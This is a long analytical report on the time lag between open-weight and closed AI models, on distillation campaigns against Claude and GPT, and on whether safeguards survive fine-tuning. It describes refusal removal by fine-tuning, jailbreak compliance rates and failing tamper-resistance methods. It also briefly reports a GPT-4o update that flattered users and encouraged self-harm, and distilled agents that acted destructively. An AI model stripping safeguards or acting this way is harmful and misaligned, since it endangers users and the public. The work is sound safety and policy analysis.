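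Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, at 95 days behind when its weights came out. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis appears in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, placed K3 third on a well-known coding benchmark but tenth on an index closer to practical work. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind overall, and at least four.

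Estimates of the lag also assume a budget for running the models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones on hacking. When the researchers let one closed model produce five times as much text per task, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An attacker may therefore make up some of the lag by spending more on a cheaper model. One long run in AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress.

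The headline figures understate the gap for anyone who can't rent a large system or doesn't want a hosting company to see what they are doing. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* points out that Mozilla compared models running in data centers. K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below.

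The lag is longer if we count unreleased models. Ergo's 177-day lag starts from Fable 5's release on June 9, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and, according to Amodei, had models of that class in February. If those models were about as capable as Fable 5, Ergo was eight months behind the announcement and nine or ten months behind Anthropic's internal models.

The date to count from depends on whether the lag is used to assess safeguards or preparation. Safeguards on a public model start to matter when it is released, so the shorter figure applies to them. A leader can start warning people and repairing software as soon as it knows what its model can do, so the longer figure applies to preparation. Followers may also have unreleased models. RedMonk found that the wait between announcing an open model and publishing its weights has generally lengthened, increasingly for commercial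 reasons.

### Rivals at the front

A leader's closest followers are other closed developers. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, according to Mantell and Stewart. Open models trailed by an average of eight points earlier in the year, which Epoch AI equated to four to six months. At that rate, Google's three-point gap equals six to ten weeks. In early September, Google had released a model that scored only 157, so a large developer can close most of a gap quickly.

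A competitor to Mythos Preview appeared even sooner, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before.

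With a rival this close, the leader's extra care can stop protecting people within weeks, unless the rival's safeguards are just as good.

### What sets the lag

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In Pilz and colleagues' model, a developer with a 7.2-fold disadvantage can match the leader's current model once training costs have halved 2.8 times. If costs halved every six months, Chinese developers would be about 17 months behind. National totals are a rough guide to how much computing power one company uses to train one model, since much of it serves customers. Still, the measured lag is so much shorter than 17 months that followers are probably getting help from elsewhere.

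Followers catch up partly through distillation and partly through better methods, which spread when developers publish them. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* says that American limits on chip sales helped push Chinese developers toward efficient designs, such as models that use only the relevant parts of their networks for each request. Moonshot's K3 uses 16 of its 896 "expert" networks at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, and the company says design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Staff who change jobs also take unpublished know-how with them, though this presumably helps American companies catch up with one another more than it helps Chinese ones.

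Chip supply may matter more for the next model than it did for K3. Mowshowitz attributes many of K3's gains to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, and expects that Moonshot won't be able to make another such jump for a while. Closed developers might also gain an advantage that is harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could train models directly on feedback from their users, which developers whose models run on other people's machines mostly don't see.

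### Shrinking or steady

*Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models were five to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Recent estimates are much lower, but whether the lag is still shrinking depends on which data series is used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks each record-setting open model on an Artificial Analysis index. *Prediction*, a post by the AI company Doubleword, averages the lag over 18 benchmarks.

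| Source | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) | 2.2 to 3.4 months (mid-2026) |
| AISI, hacking only | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Raschka, at release | 71 days (Llama 3.1, 2024) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Doubleword | just under 5 months | just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI, average | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |

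The trend depends heavily on the starting point. The gap was unusually wide when DeepSeek V3 came out and unusually narrow for Llama 3.1 a few months before, so a trend that starts with DeepSeek V3 falls steeply and one that starts with Llama 3.1 hardly moves. Doubleword's average is flat, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. The post's title predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

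Mozilla's growth rates seem to support the view that the gap is shrinking. If open models double their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5, open models will catch up in about 11 months. But METR's own estimate, also reported by Help Net Security, is that AI's software engineering ability has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. If closed models are improving at that rate, catching up would take more than three years. The forecast doesn't deserve much trust, because shortening the closed models' doubling time by just 1.3 months delays the catch-up date by more than two years.

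Old benchmarks can also make followers seem to be catching up, because leaders run out of room to improve their scores. SemiAnalysis instead compares models on the tests that mattered in each period. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla's figure for the average benchmark gap between open and closed models fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 points as closed models got better at reasoning. Interconnects calls this "perpetual catch-up", and Alexander thinks the lag has been about six months for several years.

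On balance, the figures fit a steady lag of several months better than one that keeps shrinking, though the lag varies widely from one release to the next. The strongest evidence for a shrinking lag is in hacking, but AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Barry's longer figure from October suggests the gap may have widened again, although it comes from different tests.

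A steady lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability when progress speeds up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised this to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a leader six months ahead can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower can, and this rises to 2.4 times at the faster rate. Mowshowitz made a similar point when he wrote that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models but that "the months are denser now".

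### What three to seven months allows

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the clearest test so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. They consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview, which would make the head start a little under five months. But on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview in October, so by that measure the head start had already lasted more than six months and wasn't over.

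Finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model identified the flaws being fixed and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Once such a model is available, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw and attack people who haven't installed the fix yet.

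In the worked example, where society needs three years to prepare, a lag of three to seven months lets the leader's safeguards remove 7.5% to 17.5% of the hazard under the weakest-link rule. If society needed only eight months, the same lag would let them remove 34% to 79%. So a careful developer can do a lot about flaws in software that updates itself and can give governments an early warning, but it can't expect to hold off a danger for as long as a country needs to replace old industrial equipment or stockpile a new vaccine.

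### A better measurement

Evaluators could settle much of the dispute by timing the same event for leaders and followers. They could choose a dangerous task in advance, such as a particular simulated attack, keep its details private and fix the budget for each attempt. They would record three dates: when a model inside the leading company first succeeds, when the public can first use a model that capable, and when someone can first do the task on the same budget with a downloaded model that doesn't refuse. Defenders have from the first date to the third to prepare. Under the weakest-link rule, the leader's safeguards matter from the second date to the third.

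Repeating this for several tasks and several generations of models would show whether either period is shrinking. AISI already runs suitable tests on both open and closed models. The first date is the hardest to get because only the developer knows it, but the embedded evaluators that Amodei has promised to admit could record it.

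## What distillation copies and what it leaves behind

Chinese developers are only months behind, although their shortage of computing power should put them much further back. Distillation probably explains part of the difference. A careful developer can lose its lead this way to a follower whose model may be unsafe, even though the follower learned from a model that the developer paid to make safe.

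### From answers to training data

A distiller writes questions or tasks that exercise a skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, keeps the good replies, and trains its own model, the student, to predict each reply piece by piece. With enough examples, the student can handle similar tasks that nobody gave the teacher. According to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

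The student's developer saves money because someone else has already paid for the trial and error behind the teacher's answers. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, while a large model typically learns from trillions in its first stage of training.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use a teacher. Distillers collect the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, and they have the teacher remove errors from other training data and grade the student's attempts at hard problems. With grading, the student learns from its own successful attempts rather than by imitating the teacher's answers.

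The student can learn the teacher's skill from its answers, but it doesn't get the filters, account monitoring and bans, which run on the leader's servers. The filters do limit what a distiller can collect, since a model that won't explain how to grow a pathogen gives the distiller no explanation to train on. But distillers mostly want coding and reasoning, which the teacher offers to any customer, and a student that learns to code well has some of the skill needed for hacking.

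It is harder to say whether distillation copies trained refusals. They are part of the teacher's own behavior, so they might appear in its answers and pass to the student along with the skill.

### Which habits cross over

In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on only the replies that contained nothing but numbers, and the student named cats as its favorite animal more often. They called this subliminal learning, and found that it required the teacher and student to share a base model, which is the model as it exists before a developer trains it for a particular use.

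Moonshot and Alibaba can't start from Claude's base model, because Anthropic has never published it, so this channel should carry little of Claude's character to their models. The channel may be weak anyway. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on. The effect also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in training and testing. In one setup, a student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with matching instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training.

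Other experiments suggest that a shared base model isn't always necessary. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes how Draganov and colleagues transferred biases between the Gemma and GPT families using text more open-ended than lists of numbers. They could not reliably filter out the bias even when they knew what it was. Dangerous habits can also transfer. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of a teacher with a destructive habit acted destructively on 46% to 97% of tasks that involved deleting something, though they mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions.

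Unlike a love of cats, a refusal appears only in response to a certain kind of request. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether that difference affects what distillation passes on. They trained some teacher models on a hard science exam, and others to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a particular set of common words. Then they trained student models on the teachers' replies to ordinary requests.

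The students picked up exam knowledge from their teachers but mostly did not learn to refuse. Their average exam score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%, and it rose somewhat even when they had seen only numbers from the teacher. The teachers refused at least 99% of requests with the trigger, but the students refused only 1.1% on average. That rate rose to 57.5% when students could see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word, but distillers who work through a commercial service usually get only the text.

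These were small models, and a random trigger differs from a request for help with a weapon, but Mansurov and colleagues' explanation should still apply to real safeguards. Broad knowledge slightly changes a model's answers on every subject, while a rule for rare situations doesn't affect answers about anything else, so a distiller who asks only about code will see few refusals to copy.

### Refusals have to be taught again

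Distillation can also damage the refusals a student model already has. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a general model on a medical model's harmless answers. The student picked up the medical skill, but it gave unsafe answers to 86% of hostile prompts, up from 46% before training. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 66%. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same kind of damage in several model families after distillation on harmless tasks.

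Deliberately copying a teacher's refusals works only some of the time. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though only 3.1% of attacks on o1-mini succeeded. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students trained on their teachers' safety reasoning remained less safe than those teachers. *SafeSteer* (2026) had more success with a teacher set to refuse almost everything. Its students became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests.

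A follower that wants safeguards can therefore probably get them, but doing so takes work and the result has to be checked. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models usually test whether they acquired the original model's skills but not its safety.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common manipulation technique, compared with 8% for American models. This doesn't show that distillation removed any safeguards, because DeepSeek may have put little effort into training the model to refuse. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. Z.ai, which American agencies also accuse of distillation, trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious requests.

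A developer that distills another company's model also chooses which behaviors to train into its own. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from such subjects. A careful developer's model can thus help another developer add restrictions that the careful one would not have chosen.

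### The campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

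Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the detected traffic totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS, which compares this with the 6.4 billion that R1 used in one stage of its training. A third of the total would be eight to 21 times as large as R1's figure, though CNAS says it would be larger by orders of magnitude. The traffic was also split unevenly. If all the exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek got between 1 and 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax got over 100 billion. The traffic could have mattered a great deal to MiniMax and much less to DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have had other sources.

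In a memo to a House committee the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of finding "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defenses (Taipei Times, 2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Standard reported that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks.

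The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed with a joint advisory in September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the allegations.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
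| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and attempts to manipulate Claude Code |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but didn't say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

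Most of this evidence comes from the companies that lost the data, or from their government. Outside researchers can look for signs of a teacher model because models have recognizable writing styles. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) examined models whose developers had reported no teacher and matched several of them mostly to a single source family. However, the American model Grok-4.7 was among those it matched most often to GPT. A model's style may show whose text it learned from, but not how much ability it gained from that text.

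### Main cause or one of several

Distillation is a standard technique, as Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July. Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the Allen Institute used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. The American complaint is mainly about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

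The two sides also disagree about how much distillation achieves. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. NDTV reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers replied that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In September the agencies sided with the American official, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

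The disagreement depends on how much computing power distillation saves, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI estimates that the leading companies have about ten times the computing power of their poorer rivals. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves every six months, a tenfold gap should leave those rivals about 20 months behind. If they are actually five months behind, they have made up 15 months somehow. Distillation accounts for 12 of those months, or 80%, if it lets them train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. If it only halves the computing power they need, it accounts for six months, or 40%.

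Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, which would favor Washington's view, but its evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the method. The savings can be much larger for narrow skills. On one mathematics test, distilling R1 into smaller models was equivalent to multiplying computing power by a hundred or more. Someone who wants a single dangerous skill may therefore get it sooner than the general lag suggests.

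### Close behind, but not past

Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers close to the American frontier, but he wrote on Anthropic's website in July that it can't give them equal or better AI. We should expect roughly this from plain imitation, because the student learns to give the teacher's answers. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters, the student scored 62.1% on a graduate-level science test, against 71.5% for R1. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

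But developers that catch up cheaply by imitation rarely stop there. They can train the student further by trial and error and add ideas of their own. The limit is weaker still when the teacher grades the student's work, since a teacher may be able to recognize a better solution than it could have written. GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's K3 each beat Fable 5 on some tests without leading overall, so Amodei's limit has held for general ability but not for some particular skills, including finding software flaws.

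Followers also need time to use what they copy. According to the Manhattan Institute, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Moonshot announced K3 less than two months after Fable 5 came out, so Fable could have improved only the last part of K3's training. Most of K3's abilities must have come from elsewhere.

To get ahead and stay ahead, a company that distills another developer's models would have to develop capabilities those models don't yet have. Epoch AI thinks this requires original research and a great deal of computing power. It doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can manage it, but doesn't rule it out.

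### What it costs to slow the copying

Banning accounts requires little staff time and leads to some mistaken bans, but it doesn't achieve much by itself. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. And if MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens, blocking 90% of them would still have left it with more than twice the data needed to distill R1, although newer skills such as long coding tasks probably need more.

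Other measures make the service worse for honest customers. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, so customers can't check it. Distillers have responded by asking the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer. The three agencies suggested secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. As The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

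Developers could see more if they pooled their records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Fudan University. But much of the traffic goes through cloud companies, and Amazon's cloud business promises customers that it won't share their requests with model developers.

Withholding a model stops distillers from querying it, but its developer gives up the revenue. One company's restraint also may not be enough, because copiers can learn from whichever strong model is easiest to reach. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, and Z.ai was allegedly extracting data from that model by the middle of the year, before it announced GLM-5.3. Here too, the least guarded developer may determine how long the others' caution remains effective.

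### Measuring distillation's share

The direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders can't do this, according to CNAS, because they have neither the base model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding and do worse on abstract puzzles, perhaps because science and coding are easier to distill or because Chinese companies care more about them.

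Researchers could run the paired experiment on smaller open models of several sizes to see whether the saving grows or shrinks as the models get larger. They could test refusals in the same runs to see whether the student trained without distilled data was any safer. They could also study periods when every leading developer holds back the same skill. If followers slowed down on that skill but kept pace on the ones they could still copy, distillation would explain much of how they keep up. In the calculation with a tenfold gap, a saving close to fourfold would support the American official who spoke to Reuters, and one close to twofold would support the people who disagreed.

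## Do safeguards survive once a model can be altered?

A follower can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If the follower then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can change them. How much protection remains depends largely on whether the developer changed the model's knowledge or only its responses.

### Why refusals come off easily

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a vast amount of text. Its developer then trains it on far less material to be helpful and to refuse some requests. This later training mostly affects how the model responds, so a model that refuses to discuss a toxin has still learned whatever its training text contained about that toxin. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe such training as a "wrapper" over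 abilities that stay in place and that further training can quickly revive.

Someone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals with a little extra training (fine-tuning) or by changing the parameters directly. Neither takes much effort, because the model has nothing new to learn.

In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes and without special hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's article. The altered model answered questions about a biological poison that the original had refused to discuss. With the safety group Alice, the newspaper also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards, which wrote code for stealing credit card details. The creator of the free software the newspaper used said people had made more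 than 3,500 altered models with it, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that by October, Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions that no longer refuse requests.

Filters and monitoring are even easier to avoid. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users can leave it switched off. The developer also cannot fix a mistake in every copy of the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b,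 an open-weight model it released that August, which people were later downloading over three million times a month.

### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model until the attack stops working. Another, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material so that it can't produce a useful answer.

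These methods have mostly disappointed. Their inventors often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, even the best protections fail within several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. The protections seem to fail partly because each method prepares a model for a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. Casper and colleagues also say there may be fundamental limits to how well further training can remove knowledge a model has already learned.

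### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried removing dangerous material from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. A small classifier could then check these and restore the harmless ones. This screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total.

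The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on one set of questions about biological threats, in which they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. The questions were harmless stand-ins because the researchers did not want to test or publish real weapons knowledge.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with protections added after pretraining had withstood in earlier studies.

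O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't many in absolute terms. An attacker who can manage 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill for thousands more, and Casper and colleagues think the extra computing might cost only tens of dollars. The main obstacle may be finding good training material. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of about 24,000 documents, part of a larger set of data and tests that cost its creators over $200,000. Assembling a collection that taught someone to build an actual weapon would presumably require rarer expertise, though nobody knows how good the material would have to be.

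An attacker can also skip retraining and give the model a document that contains the answer. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of protections stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much. That seems right for an expert, but a novice may not know what to search for, and a model without virology knowledge might also search badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this.

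Filtering also works better on knowledge than on tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without precise knowledge, whereas facts about dangerous viruses come from a small share of documents. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could even leave a model too "naive" to notice when someone was using it maliciously. A developer that filters its data therefore still has to train the model to behave well.

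### A model with removable parts

Filtering virology out of the training data takes that knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without it, but would have to pay for most of the training twice.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The developer adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, for example, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

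In their most realistic experiment, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering did. The modular method produced the five versions they compared from one training run, while filtering would have required five. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, that one run yields 16 versions.

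The method is also less affected than filtering by mistakes in labeling the data. The researchers measured how much knowledge of a subject remained by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it performed equally well on that subject. With only half of the training text labeled, a modular model without the relevant module matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model matched one 85% of the way through, because it learned from all the sensitive text that nobody had labeled. What the modular network learned from unlabeled virology text seems to have ended up mostly in the virology module anyway. Developers will never label trillions of words perfectly, so this could be the method's most useful property.

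Roland and colleagues tested seven sizes of model, up to 5 billion parameters, and found that removal became more effective with size, relative to an ordinary model. Anthropic notes, however, that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The attack was also weak. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would recover part of the knowledge.

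Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. But the developer of an open-weight model could use the method to delete the virology module before publishing the weights, and keep the full model on its own servers for approved biologists. It would then not have to give up those customers to protect everyone else.

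### Why hacking is harder to leave out

Moonshot, one of the followers, made the most prominent recent attempt to remove a dangerous skill. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping general coding. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had found such material both in the text for a middle stage of training and in the tasks the model practices by trial and error.

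On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures meant to curb its hacking ability (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). Its predecessor had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The measures therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor that it would have had without them.

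Hacking skill may also be easier to restore than the biology knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it still has whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and Moonshot mainly left out further practice. The two scores compare the models before anyone has tried to restore the skill.

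Dangerous biology depends on specialized facts that most users never need, while hacking depends much more on general abilities that customers pay for, such as understanding unfamiliar code, using software tools and keeping track of a long task. Finding a flaw also takes the same ability whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate the two uses.

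OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss supports this explanation. When its researchers trained the model specifically on hacking challenges, it hardly improved. Most of its failures had little to do with security and came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon. If general skill is the bottleneck, a developer that makes its model better at programming will also make it better at hacking, even without any hacking material in the training data.

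An attacker can probably also restore a model's hacking skill more easily than its biology skill. A computer can check immediately whether an attack on a test machine worked, so the model can practice thousands of times. Practicing biology requires a laboratory and takes much longer.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

A developer can't stop people from altering a published model, but it can test an altered version before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train an equally good model from scratch.

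Researchers first trained a model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it remained as capable as before. They then trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, using a web browser and specialist data. Separately, they trained it to be as good as possible at hacking.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it scored one point higher. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528. In hacking, it was behind o3 throughout, and neither model got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

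OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the decision to release. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not done so. The second was whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI's case for release therefore rested on how little harm the model could do without its refusals, and did not depend on the refusals lasting.

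This reasoning is sound only for a model that is weak enough. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level if progress continues. They may also have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. Attackers will have better tools in a few years, and the weights will still be available. But the researchers did not give rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated the marginal risk from gpt-oss. They warn that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little.

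The study also casts some doubt on filtering. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything on their subject. A model that reads half of the biology papers may learn most of what the other half would have taught it. But it means a developer can say it filtered its data even if the filtering achieved little.

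As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They also criticize OpenAI for judging its model by an internal standard that moves as other models improve.

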